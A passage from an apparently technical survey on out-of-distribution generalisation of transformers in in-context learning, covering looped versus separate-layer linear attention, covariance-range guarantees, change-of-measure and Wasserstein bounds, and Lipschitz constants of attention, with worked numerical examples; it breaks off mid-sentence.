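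To answer a query $u_k$ correctly, the layer has to put all its attention on the examples with the same input. Let $p_n$ be the total attention on the examples with input $u_n$. The contribution of the query $u_k$ to the test loss is

$$L_k = \frac{1}{2K}\Big[(1-p_k)^2 + \sum_{n\neq k} p_n^2\Big], \qquad p_n = \frac{e^{s_n}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}} .$$

Deng and colleagues derive the scores $s_n$ that result from training by gradient descent. If $V$ is the matrix with columns $v_i$, and $\bar v = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\sum_i v_i$ is the normalised average of the training inputs, then

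$$s_n = c\,\big(u_n^\top V V^\top u_k - \langle u_n,\bar v\rangle\langle u_k,\bar v\rangle\big),$$

where $c$ grows logarithmically as the training loss falls.

With $K = 10$ and a training loss of 0.001 per query vector, $c$ is about 4.06. If the test vectors are orthogonal to all the training vectors, every score is 0, so the layer spreads its attention evenly and the loss per query vector rises to 0.045, compared with 0.05 for a model that always outputs 0. If the test vectors span the same space as the training vectors and their inner products with $\bar v$ hardly change, the error stays small.

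Deng and colleagues point out that spanning the same space isn't enough by itself. If the test set includes $\bar v$, then all the scores are 0 when $\bar v$ is the query, and the layer guesses at random even though $\bar v$ is a combination of training inputs.

The training data don't fully determine the attention matrix. Adding any multiple of $\bar v\bar v^\top$ to it shifts every score in every training prompt by the same amount, and the softmax cancels that shift. All these matrices therefore have the same training loss, but they give different outputs for the query $\bar v$. Linear attention doesn't cancel the shift, which is one reason the optimistic result about subspaces doesn't carry over to softmax attention with new inputs.

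### Replacing the Gaussian in training

When training recovers a correct rule, the test distribution can vary widely, but each proof still needs a named training distribution. The proofs depend on the Gaussian shape to different degrees. For the teacher model with $\sigma$ equal to the identity, the population loss is quadratic in the inputs, so any training distribution with the same means and covariances leads to the same weights. A different covariance $\Sigma$ would break the proof, because the first gradient step from zero would point along $V^*\Sigma$ instead of $V^*$, and the problem would no longer reduce to a few scalars. With ReLU, the loss depends on more than the covariance.

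In the logistic case, the constant $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is the average of an exponential under a Gaussian distribution. A different distribution would change this constant, and one that isn't rotationally symmetric need not lead to two scalars.

These theorems also all concern the population loss, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they chose to make the analysis tractable.

One experiment used real images instead of Gaussian data. The teacher was the first layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, and the transformer learned to imitate it on the same images, each cut into 81 patches. The cosine similarity between the transformer's value matrix and the teacher's rose above 0.9. The attention weights matched the teacher's except at the first and last nine patches. Those patches are almost blank, so the training loss hardly depends on the attention they receive.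 On a test image with ink near the edge, these mismatched attention weights would affect the output.

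## Guarantees over every covariance in a range

A one-layer regression model fails on new covariances even when its training prompts contain many different ones. Gatmiry and colleagues study whether more layers solve this problem for distributions over covariance matrices with eigenvalues between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A model with separate weights in each layer can fit every training covariance perfectly and still make huge errors on the ones in between. A looped model, which uses the same weights in every layer, is accurate over almost the whole range if it has enough loops and its training data include enough large covariances.

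### One root per layer

Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs in one prompt (the $\hat\Lambda$ of the previous section). Gatmiry and colleagues mostly use a restricted form of linear attention, in which each layer leaves the inputs alone and changes only the labels. Layer $t$ then has a single learned matrix $A_t$ and performs one step of gradient descent on the prompt's examples, with $A_t$ in place of the step size. The labels are noiseless, and after $L$ layers the error on the query is exactly

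$$y - \hat y = w^\top (I-\Sigma A_1)(I-\Sigma A_2)\cdots(I-\Sigma A_L)\,x_{\mathrm{query}} .$$

The prompt's inputs affect this error only through $\Sigma$, so they can follow a distribution of any shape. Gatmiry and colleagues average the error over Gaussian task vectors with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$ and Gaussian queries with covariance $\Sigma$. As in the single-Gaussian analysis, the average depends only on these covariances, so the task vectors and queries need not be Gaussian. Only the distribution of $\Sigma$ remains to be specified.

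The simplest case has $\Sigma = sI$ and $A_t = a_t I$, where $s$ and $a_t$ are numbers. The product of matrices is then a polynomial in $s$,

$$p(s) = (1-a_1 s)(1-a_2 s)\cdots(1-a_L s),$$

and the expected squared error is $d\,p(s)^2$. A model that always answers 0 has an expected squared error of $d$, so $p(s)^2$ is the error relative to that model, and a value above 1 is worse than no answer at all.

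Each layer contributes one root, at $s = 1/a_t$, the variance that this layer handles perfectly. Since $p(0) = 1$ whatever the weights, a model that solves every prompt in the range needs a polynomial that falls from 1 at $s = 0$ to near zero by $s = \alpha$ and stays near zero until $s = \beta$.

### How many layers a range requires

A polynomial of low degree can't do this. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that restricted attention needs on the order of $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$ layers. A model with fewer layers, whatever its weights, gets the answer to some prompt in the class wrong by a constant fraction of the correct value. Chebyshev polynomials, which oscillate with equal height across the interval, are the best polynomials for this purpose. Layers with their roots at the Chebyshev points achieve an error of at most $\varepsilon\|w\|\|x_{\mathrm{query}}\|$ at a depth of order $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

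For a looped model, all the roots of $p$ are in the same place, and the gradient-descent construction needs order $(\beta/\alpha)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ loops. For $\beta/\alpha = 100$, keeping $|p|$ below 0.01 on the whole range takes 231 loops, compared with 27 separate layers.

Without the restriction, a layer can also change the inputs, and the degree of the polynomial can triple with each layer. This lowers the lower bound to order $\log(\beta/\alpha)$. Gatmiry and colleagues cite a construction by Fu and colleagues (2023) that achieves this rate with a loop and eight extra layers. It runs Newton's method for inverting a matrix, which squares the remaining error at each step. So with unrestricted attention, sharing weights does not increase the order of the number of layers needed.

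The lower bounds hold for linear attention and for attention with a ReLU in place of the softmax. The upper bounds show only that good weights exist, and training may produce different ones.

### Two layers, two training variances

Suppose that half the training prompts have $s = 1$ and the other half $s = 8$. Two separate layers can place one root on each value:

$$p(s) = (1-s)\Big(1-\frac s8\Big).$$

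The training loss is zero, but at $s = 4.5$, $p(s) = -3.5 \times 0.4375 \approx -1.53$, so the relative error is about 2.34. The model does worse than always answering 0 at every variance between about 2.44 and 6.56.

With one shared weight, $p(s) = (1-as)^2$. The training loss is proportional to $(1-a)^4 + (1-8a)^4$, which is lowest at $a = 3/17$, so $p$ has its double root at $s \approx 5.67$.

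| Variance $s$ | Relative error, separate layers | Relative error, shared weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 1.06 | 0.10 |
| 4.5 | 2.34 | 0.002 |
| 6.5 | 1.06 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.03 |

The shared weight's relative error never exceeds 0.46 for $s$ between 1 and 8, but its average relative error on the training data is 0.24 instead of 0, and it predicts poorly at $s = 1$. More loops reduce these errors. With ten loops, the best weight is about 0.213, and the worst relative error on the range is about 0.008.

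Separate layers fail here even though they have enough capacity. With roots at about 2.03 and 6.97, two layers keep the relative error below 0.19 on the whole range, while no shared weight can get it below 0.36 with two loops. But these separate weights have an error of about 0.19 on both training values, so minimising the training loss leads to the roots at 1 and 8 instead.

### Errors that grow with depth

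Gatmiry and colleagues prove that this failure can occur at any depth $L$ and for any range with $\beta/\alpha \ge 10$. Their training distribution is uniform over $L$ covariance matrices. One is $\beta I$, and the others have all their eigenvalues between $\alpha$ and $2\alpha$. Weights that make each layer invert a different one of these matrices give zero training loss, so they are a global minimiser.

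Now take a test matrix with all its eigenvalues between $8\alpha$ and $(1-\delta')\beta$. For each of the $L-1$ layers that invert a small matrix, $\Sigma^{1/2}A_t\Sigma^{1/2}$ has eigenvalues of at least $8\alpha/2\alpha = 4$, and $|1-4| = 3$. These layers therefore multiply the squared error by at least 9 each, while the layer that inverts $\beta I$ multiplies it by at least $\delta'^2$. If the test law $Q$ gives such matrices a probability of at least $\varepsilon$, its loss satisfies

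$$L_Q \ge \varepsilon\,\delta'^2\, d\, 9^{L-1}.$$

The published theorem has $\delta'$ where its proof yields $\delta'^2$, but this doesn't affect the growth with depth. With ten layers, $d = 10$ and $\delta' = 1/2$, moving one prompt in 100 million into this region is enough to make the expected loss at least 9.7. That is about the same as for a model that always answers 0, although the model still makes no error on nearly every prompt. Gatmiry and colleagues state the result using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A shift of order $L/(d\,9^{L-1})$ in this distance can produce a constant loss.

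This is an existence claim about one constructed training law and one global minimiser. In the two-layer example, the training values determine both roots, so every minimiser fails in the same way. With three layers and the same two training variances, the third root doesn't affect the training loss and can lie anywhere. If it lies at 4.5, the relative error never exceeds 0.21 between 1 and 8, but if it lies at 1, the relative error reaches about 40. The theorem doesn't establish which of these minimisers training would reach.

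### Why large training covariances protect a looped model

A loop with weight $a$ shrinks the error for variances below $2/a$ and amplifies it for variances above $2/a$, as the repeated gradient step in the previous section does.

Training data with variances near $\beta$ rule out a weight that is too large. If $2/a$ were well below $\beta$, the loss on those prompts would grow exponentially with the number of loops. The weight $a = 1/\beta$ has a loss of at most $d$ on every prompt in the range, so the larger weight couldn't be the minimiser. This argument needs large variances in every direction, and Gatmiry and colleagues define a condition that supplies them. A training law is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ right-spread-out if, for every unit vector $v$,

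$$P\big(v^\top \Sigma\, v \ge (1-\delta)\beta\big) \ge \varepsilon .$$

The condition requires each direction to have nearly the largest allowed variance in at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts. The law with variances 1 and 8 is $(1/2, 0)$ right-spread-out. The law with $L$ matrices in the negative theorem is $(1/L, 0)$ right-spread-out, so the condition isn't enough to give a guarantee for transformers with separate layers.

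Let $A^*$ be the shared matrix with the lowest population loss among those with $\alpha I \preceq A^{-1} \preceq \beta I$, and let $\varepsilon' \le \varepsilon$. For every test law on covariance matrices with eigenvalues between $\alpha$ and $(1-\delta')\beta$, the proof by Gatmiry and colleagues gives

$$L_Q(A^*) \le \max\Big\{\varepsilon',\; d\Big(1-\frac\alpha\beta\Big)^{L}\Big\}, \qquad \delta' = \delta + \frac{2\ln(d/\varepsilon')}{L}.$$

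The published theorem is stronger: it has the minimum of $\varepsilon'$ and $(1-\alpha/\beta)^{2L}$, and no factor 2 in $\delta'$. It is false, because the two-loop example contradicts it. In one dimension with $\varepsilon' = 0.2$, the published theorem would limit the loss to 0.2 for all test variances between 1 and about 1.56, but the loss near variance 1 is 0.46.

The corrected bound is still a many-to-many guarantee. It covers every right-spread-out training distribution and, for each one, every test distribution on the slightly narrower range, including distributions over matrices that never occur in training. But it requires many loops. With $d = 10$, $\beta/\alpha = 8$, $\delta = 0$ and a target loss of 0.01, the guarantee extends to $0.9\beta$ only with 139 or more loops.

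Gatmiry and colleagues also prove that if a model's loss changes monotonically with depth for every covariance, all its layers must have the same weights. Conversely, the loss of a looped model, whose layers share weights, becomes monotone after enough loops, but it may be rising. Only a different approach, which makes the loss decrease at every layer during training, addresses this directly.

### Loops trained on a single covariance

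Without large covariances in training, a loop can amplify errors just as separate layers do. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) had already analysed a looped model trained on Gaussian inputs with one covariance $\Sigma^*$. For long prompts, the best shared matrix is close to the inverse of $\Sigma^*$. The paper also proves that gradient flow gets close to the minimum when $\Sigma^*$ is the identity. The later paper has no such training guarantee for its wider class.

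Their out-of-distribution bound applies to each prompt separately, so it needs no test distribution. For $\Sigma^* = I$, training prompts of $N$ examples and any test prompt with $\zeta I \preceq \Sigma \preceq (2-\zeta)I$, where $0 < \zeta < 1$, it is

$$(\hat y - y)^2 \le (1+\eta)^2(1+\eta-\zeta)^{2L}\,\|x_{\mathrm{query}}\|^2\|w\|^2, \qquad \eta = 16\Big(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt N}\Big)^{1/(2L)} .$$

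The upper limit just below 2 is the condition $s < 2/a$ with $a = 1$. As the training prompts get longer, $\eta$ goes to zero and the bound shrinks by a factor $(1-\zeta)^2$ per loop. The bound guarantees nothing for prompts of realistic length, because with two loops and $d = 10$, even $\eta < 1$ requires more than $10^{16}$ examples per prompt.

Trained models did much better than this in experiments. Gatmiry and colleagues trained looped models on 10-dimensional data with identity covariance and tested them on data with a different covariance. The loss was small, though higher than on the original covariance. Models trained with two or five loops kept improving on both covariances when run for more loops than in training.

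Beyond the limit of 2, adding loops increases the error. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, derive the exact loss for long prompts when a looped linear-attention model trained on covariance $\Sigma^*$ is tested on a new covariance $\Sigma'$. The $L$ loops multiply the error by $(I - \Sigma^{*-1}\Sigma')^L$. For training variance 1 and test variance 4, the relative error is $9^L$, the same growth rate as in the theorem about separate layers.

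Experiments with softmax attention also show that looping can hurt. In *Looped Transformers Are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer GPT-2 block in a loop on linear regression with standard Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions. They compared it with an ordinary 12-layer model that had twelve times as many parameters. The looped model did better on inputs with a skewed covariance, but worse when they multiplied all inputs by 3.

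Multiplying by 3 raises the variance from 1 to 9, and the training data contained nothing similar, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem about right-spread-out laws. It does show that weight sharing alone doesn't generally make a model robust, since the ordinary model had the same training distribution and did better. Yang and colleagues conclude that their looped model imitates an algorithm only on the input distribution it was trained on. Gatmiry and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that loops are robust, but it also reports inputs on which the looped model did worse than the ordinary one.

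### Whether training finds the bad weights

Neither theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues shows that training reaches the global minimiser it describes. For separate layers, results from Bordelon and colleagues suggest that it may not. They consider training prompts whose covariance matrices all have the same eigenvalues but randomly rotated axes. No single matrix can invert all of these, and gradient flow instead makes every $A_t$ a multiple of the identity, which gives ordinary gradient descent. They also show that layers that all start at zero stay equal throughout training, so the model with separate layers behaves exactly like the looped one.

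This is because swapping two layers doesn't change the loss, so equal layers have equal gradients. The same holds in the example with variances 1 and 8, where gradient flow from $a_1 = a_2$ ends at $a_1 = a_2 = 3/17$.

However, that point is a saddle. If $a_1$ increases and $a_2$ decreases by the same small amount, the error falls at both training variances. The loss is a convex quadratic function of $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1a_2$, so away from the line $a_1 = a_2$ the gradient is zero only where the loss is zero. From any start with $a_1 \ne a_2$, gradient flow therefore ends with roots at 1 and 8 and the large errors between them. The protection requires $a_1$ and $a_2$ to start exactly equal, which they would not with the usual random initialisation.

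The random rotations vary the directions of the covariance but not its eigenvalues, so the learned step size is still too large for inputs with much larger variance.

Gatmiry and colleagues compared trained models directly, using restricted linear attention, $d = 10$ and 20 examples per prompt. The covariances were $sI$, with 2, 5 or 9 training values of $s$ spaced evenly between 1 and 8. At test time, $s$ came from windows extending up to 0.5 on either side of the training values. The looped model was more robust in all three cases, with the largest advantage when there were two training values. Its loss hardly changed as the windows widened when there were nine.

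These shifts are small. With two training values, the test never used a variance between 1.5 and 7.5, where the two-layer example has its largest errors. Within the windows, separate layers in that example would still have a lower average error than the shared weight, so the measured advantage of looping must have another cause, perhaps the greater depth of the trained models. But with nine training values, the widest windows cover the whole range, so the looped model's steady loss there is good evidence for robustness inside the range.

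These theorems rely on linear attention. Softmax attention doesn't compute a polynomial in $\Sigma$, so the root-counting argument doesn't apply, and extending the theorems to softmax attention would require a different proof.

### An error bound from the prompt itself

One result of Gatmiry and colleagues holds for shared and separate layers alike. As each layer performs its gradient step, it replaces the labels of the examples with residuals, the part of each label that the model hasn't yet explained. Let $r_1, \dots, r_N$ be the residuals after some layer. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

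$$|y - \hat y| \le \sqrt{x_{\mathrm{query}}^\top \Sigma^{-1} x_{\mathrm{query}}}\;\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N r_i^2}\, .$$

Gatmiry and colleagues use this to decide when to stop adding layers. The bound applies to any prompt with noiseless linear labels and an invertible $\Sigma$, whatever the training distribution was, and its right-hand side can be computed without knowing the correct answer. In the two-layer example at $s = 4.5$, the residuals are 1.53 times the original labels, so a user could see that the model had failed. With noisy labels the inequality does not hold in this form, because small residuals can also mean the model has fitted the noise.

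### A task without a scale problem

Regression loops fail on large covariances because the factor $1-as$ can exceed 1 in absolute value. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) studies a task in which the corresponding factor never exceeds 1. The model receives a matrix $X$ of data vectors and a random starting vector, and must output the leading principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. Each layer applies linear attention and then layer normalisation, which rescales every token to length 1.

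They train the whole loop by gradient descent on the population loss, whereas Zhang and Cao trained one layer and repeated it by hand. Each pass through the loop multiplies the current vector $b$ by $I + \rho XX^\top$, where $\rho$ is a single learned number, and rescales the result to length 1. During training $\rho$ grows without limit, so the term $\rho XX^\top$ dominates and the loop approaches the power method, a standard algorithm that repeatedly multiplies a vector by $XX^\top$.

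The training law can be any distribution of matrices with columns of length 1 that is unchanged by rotations, under a technical condition that keeps the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ away from zero on average. The test law needs only columns of length 1. Let $\lambda_1$ be the largest eigenvalue of the test matrix $XX^\top$ and $\lambda_2$ the next distinct one. If the starting vector makes an angle $\phi_0 < 90^\circ$ with the leading principal subspace, the angle $\phi_L$ after $L$ loops satisfies, in the limit of infinite training,

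$$\sin\phi_L \le \tan\phi_0\,\Big(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\Big)^L .$$

Since $\lambda_2 < \lambda_1$ by definition, the bound shrinks with every loop for every test matrix, and the guarantee needs no range $[\alpha,\beta]$. How quickly it shrinks still depends on the data, through the eigenvalue ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$. With a starting angle of 45 degrees and ten loops, the bound is about 0.001 if the ratio is 0.5 and about 0.9 if it is 0.99.

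The exact result requires layer normalisation. Wu and colleagues show that a layer without it settles at a finite $\rho$ even when trained on the correct output of each power step, and repeating that layer converges more slowly. In their experiments, which used 10,000 training matrices with 16 dimensions and 32 columns, the weights had the predicted pattern and grew at roughly the predicted rate. The theorem, like those for regression, assumes the population loss rather than a finite training set.

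## Bounds that grow with the distance between training and test data

The guarantees for looped regression models depend on knowing which function the trained network computes. Two general inequalities bound test error using much less information. Change of measure multiplies a model's training error by a factor that depends on the density ratio between the test and training distributions. A Lipschitz bound adds to the training error the distance that probability has to move between the two distributions, times the most the loss can change per unit of distance. Neither requires a named distribution, but both bounds get worse as the distributions move apart, often so quickly that they guarantee nothing.

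### Reweighting the training error

Let $\pi$ be the training law over tasks, $\mu$ the test law, and $h(P) \ge 0$ a model's error on task $P$. If $\mu$ has a density ratio $d\mu/d\pi$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[h] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[h\,\frac{d\mu}{d\pi}\Big] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi[h^2]}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1},$$

because $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$ is the average of the squared ratio under $\pi$. If $h$ never exceeds $H$, then $\mathbb{E}_\pi[h^2] \le H\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]$, so a small average error in training implies a small average error in testing.

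Ma and colleagues apply this to in-context learning. They define a task as a joint distribution $P$ of inputs and labels. Each of the $B$ training prompts has its own task, drawn from $\pi$, and contains $N$ examples and a query. Their predictor $f$ is the transformer with the lowest empirical loss, with its output clipped to the interval from $-R$ to $R$. This interval must contain the expected label $m_P(x)$ for every task $P$ and input $x$.

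The proof compares $f$ with the Bayesian predictor $g_\pi$, which returns the expected label given the whole prompt when tasks come from $\pi$. No function has a lower population loss. Since $g_\pi$ is a conditional mean, the excess loss of $f$ in training equals its average squared distance from $g_\pi$:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_\pi(f)\big] - L_\pi(g_\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\mathbb{E}_P\big[(f-g_\pi)^2\big].$$

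Now let $h(P)$ be this squared distance averaged over prompts from task $P$ alone. It is at most $4R^2$, so its average under the test law is at most $2R\sqrt{(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1)\,\mathcal{E}}$. The squared distance from $f$ to $m_P$ is at most twice the squared distance from $f$ to $g_\pi$ plus twice that from $g_\pi$ to $m_P$. The excess risk on the test law is therefore at most

$$4R\sqrt{\big(\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1\big)\,\mathcal{E}} \;+\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\mathbb{E}_P\big[(g_\pi-m_P)^2\big].$$

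If the divergence is finite, the square-root term goes to zero as training improves. The other term measures how well the Bayesian predictor learns a task from $N$ examples, averaged over $\mu$. Ma and colleagues bound it for each task separately, so the bound holds however $\mu$ weights the tasks. Therefore, only the square-root term depends on the size of the shift.

### A shift of three standard deviations

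Suppose a single parameter indexes the tasks and follows $N(0,1)$ in training and $N(m,1)$ in testing, and all the tasks' functions take values between $-1$ and 1. Then $\chi^2+1 = e^{m^2}$. With an excess training loss of $10^{-6}$, the shift term is as follows.

| Shift $m$ | $\chi^2+1$ | Shift term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 8.9 million | 11.9 |

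The excess risk cannot exceed 4 in this example, so the bound is useless at a shift of 4. At a shift of 3, reducing the shift term to 0.01 would require an excess training loss of about $8\times10^{-10}$.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is not very loose here. A model could match $g_\pi$ except when the parameter exceeds about 5.03, where it is off by 2. Such parameters are so rare in training that the excess loss is still $10^{-6}$. At a shift of 3, about 2% of test tasks have them, so the average squared distance from $g_\pi$ is about 0.085, compared with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound of 0.18. A proof that uses only the average training error therefore can't improve on this bound by much more than a factor of two.

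The divergence is infinite, and the bound therefore gives no guarantee, when test tasks fall outside the training support and sometimes even when the two supports coincide. For a training law $N(0,1)$ and a test law $N(0,s)$, $\chi^2+1$ equals $1/\sqrt{s(2-s)}$ for $s<2$ and is infinite for $s\ge 2$, so doubling the variance of the parameter is enough to make the divergence infinite. A test law concentrated on one task also has infinite divergence from any continuous training law, even if that task lies in the middle of the training range.

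### Easier tasks need fewer examples

Ma and colleagues train on a mixture $\pi = \sum_\alpha \lambda_\alpha \pi_\alpha$, in which $\pi_\alpha$ generates regression functions of smoothness $\alpha$ (roughly, the number of derivatives a function has). The test distribution $\mu$ is close to one component $\pi_\beta$. Mixing loosens the bound only a little, because $\chi^2(\mu,\pi)+1$ is at most $(\chi^2(\mu,\pi_\beta)+1)/\lambda_\beta$. If $\pi_\beta$ supplies 1% of the training tasks, the shift term is at most 10 times as large as it would be if $\pi_\beta$ supplied all of them.

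For functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube, they prove that a large enough transformer, trained on enough prompts, has an excess risk of at most

$$C\,N^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

for every test law with $\chi^2(\mu,\pi_\beta) \le \kappa$. The model isn't told $\beta$, yet it learns smoother functions at a faster rate. With $d = 1$, the exponent is 0.8 for $\beta = 2$ and about 0.89 for $\beta = 4$. If the functions depend on only $r$ linear combinations of the inputs, $r$ replaces $d$ in the exponent. Ma and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for test laws with a bounded density ratio: even an estimator that knows $\mu$ can't achieve a faster rate.

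The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $\kappa$, but the thresholds for "large enough" and "enough prompts" both grow with $\kappa$. The theorem gives no value for either threshold, and no rate at which $\mathcal{E}$ falls with $B$. Sampling bounds for test data from the training distribution can supply such rates.

A more serious restriction is that all training tasks in these theorems share one input distribution. Any change to that distribution at test time puts every test task outside the training support, so the divergence is infinite. The theorems therefore don't cover the covariate shift that makes one-layer linear attention fail, although the general inequality could if the input distribution varied in training.

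Ma and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on functions of one linear combination of five inputs, with 30 examples per prompt and smoothness 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. On 100,000 new functions, the error fell as smoothness rose, and it changed little when they shifted the distribution of the functions. The logarithm of the error was approximately linear in $2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)$, as the theory predicts if $C$ is the same for every smoothness. This comparison uses only four smoothness values and one prompt length, so it supports the adaptivity result but doesn't directly test the rate in $N$.

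### Moving probability instead of reweighting it

A Lipschitz bound can handle test data outside the training support. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, and $W_1(P,Q)$ is the Wasserstein distance (the smallest average distance that probability has to move), then averaging the change in loss over the best way to move the probability gives

$$L_Q \le L_P + \Lambda\,W_1(P,Q).$$

For two point masses 0.01 apart, the chi-squared divergence is infinite but $W_1$ is 0.01.

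Nothing prevents $P$ from being the training sample itself, with probability $1/B$ on each example. Then every test law $Q$ within a distance $r$ of the sample satisfies

$$L_Q \le \hat L_B + \Lambda r .$$

This finite-sample guarantee holds for any training set, with no assumption about how the data were sampled. It covers only distributions within that distance, and the distribution that generated the data may be farther away.

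Better training reduces $\hat L_B$ but leaves $\Lambda r$ unchanged because, as described earlier, labelling rules that agree on all the training data can still differ away from it. In the change-of-measure bound, the shift instead multiplies a quantity that training can reduce.

The constant $\Lambda$ depends on both the model and the labelling rule. If predictions and labels lie between $-1$ and 1 and have Lipschitz constants $\Lambda_f$ and $\Lambda_y$, the squared error has a Lipschitz constant of at most $4(\Lambda_f+\Lambda_y)$. With both equal to 1, a shift of 0.01 adds at most 0.08 to the loss. With $\Lambda_f = 1{,}000$, the bound allows an increase of about 40, which is ten times the largest possible loss.

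### Why attention can have a large Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard softmax attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A three-token example shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers 0, $s$ and $-s$, let every weight matrix equal 1, and leave out the residual term. The output at the first token is an average of the three tokens with weights proportional to $e^{x_1x_i}$, which is 0 when $x_1 = 0$. A small change $\varepsilon$ in the first token changes that output by about

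$$\frac{2s^2+1}{3}\,\varepsilon .$$

With $s = 10$, moving the token from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to about 5.8. Since $s$ has no upper limit, no constant works for all inputs.

Dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because its scores are products of tokens. A change in one token gets multiplied by the size of the others, and the layer then multiplies the changed weights by the tokens again. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) rules out the softmax function as the cause by proving that its output changes by at most half as much as the scores it receives. Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention, a variant that scores tokens by the distance between them and has a finite constant. Another remedy is to rescale queries and keys to length 1 before taking their inner product.

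Bounding token size also makes the constant finite, but it can still grow with the sequence length $n$. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves a bound of $C\sqrt n$ on the local Lipschitz constant, which measures sensitivity near a given input, where $C$ depends on the weights and the maximum token size. The constant measured in BERT and GPT-2 grew like $n^{1/4}$ on real text, but like $\sqrt n$ on specially constructed inputs. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore multiplies the constant by about 3 on text and by 10 in the worst case.

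In *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) derive a tighter local bound that depends on how attention is distributed over the tokens. The softmax is most sensitive, with the full factor of 1/2, when two tokens share the attention equally. It is much less sensitive when one token has nearly all the attention or many tokens share it evenly. Yudin and colleagues use this to design JaSMin, a penalty that lowers the local constant during training.

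A local constant on training inputs is not enough for a Wasserstein bound, though, because the loss can change much faster somewhere between a training input and the test input. The bound also grows with depth, because the constant of a stack is bounded by the product of its layers' constants. For 12 layers with a constant of 3 each, that product is 531,441. It is often pessimistic, since the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. But Gatmiry and colleagues constructed linear-attention models with separate layers in which errors do grow exponentially with depth.

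### Penalising movement through the layers

In *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) change the training objective to influence the constant that training produces. The tokens $X$ start at the embedded input and move with velocity $dX/dt = f(X,t)$ for a time $T$, where $f$ is a stack of transformer blocks. An output layer of norm $c$ then produces the prediction. Training minimises the usual loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^T\|f\|^2dt$, which penalises movement of the tokens.

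They study the best possible velocity field for this objective, with a loss that is convex in the final tokens. If $\lambda > Tc^2$, the outputs $\tilde y_1, \tilde y_2$ for two embedded inputs $X_1, X_2$ with labels $y_1, y_2$ satisfy

$$\|\tilde y_1-\tilde y_2\| \le \Big(1-\frac{Tc^2}{\lambda}\Big)^{-1}\Big(c\,\|X_1-X_2\| + \frac{Tc^2}{\lambda}\|y_1-y_2\|\Big).$$

With $T = c = 1$ and $\lambda = 2$, the output changes by at most twice the change in the input plus the change in the label. Kan and colleagues combine this stability with distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst loss over a set of distributions. They then bound the expected loss for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the training sample.

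A bound for a real input shift must include how fast the labels change. In their theorem about shifts in the input distribution, Kan and colleagues consider each target label separately and keep only the constant $c(1-Tc^2/\lambda)^{-1}$, which is 2 in this example. Inputs with different labels can violate a bound that uses only this constant. With one-dimensional inputs, labels $y = 10x$ and the loss $\frac12(\tilde y-y)^2$, the best model outputs $4x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 4, and steeper labels raise it further.

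The example also shows a loss of accuracy, because the correct output is $10x$. For this loss function, the condition $\lambda > Tc^2$ means that the output always moves less than halfway to the label from the value it would have if the tokens didn't move. Learning a better embedding can reduce that gap, but there is a trade-off between stability and accuracy.

Kan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks. On OpenWebText, a GPT-2 model's test loss fell from 3.21 to 3.03 with the same number of parameters. Part of the improvement comes from the continuous-time design. On handwritten digits, that design alone raised accuracy from 93.0% to 96.8%, and adding the penalty raised it to 97.1%. All these are ordinary test scores, not measurements under a shift of known size, so they provide little evidence about the Wasserstein bound.

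### A finite-sample version

*Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (Akman, Saldi and Yüksel, 2026) avoids the convexity condition. It assumes that tokens and weights stay in closed, bounded sets, and treats each layer's weights as the control inputs of a dynamical system. Its distributions are joint distributions of inputs and targets, so a change in the labelling rule also counts towards the distance. The loss is the squared Wasserstein distance between the network's output tokens and the target tokens.

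If one layer can increase the distance between two inputs by at most a factor $\ell$, the loss after $L$ layers has a Lipschitz constant of at most

$$\Lambda = b\,\max\{1,\ell^{\,L}\},$$

where $b$ is a bound that follows from the limited range of the tokens. This holds for all permitted weights at once, so it applies to whatever weights training returns. With $\ell = 2$, the factor $\ell^L$ is 4,096 for 12 layers and about 17 million for 24.

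For the finite-sample result, Akman and colleagues round tokens, weights and distributions to a finite grid. Let $|\mathcal{Z}|$ be the number of possible input–target pairs on the grid and $D$ the largest distance between two of them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the sample of $B$ pairs lies within

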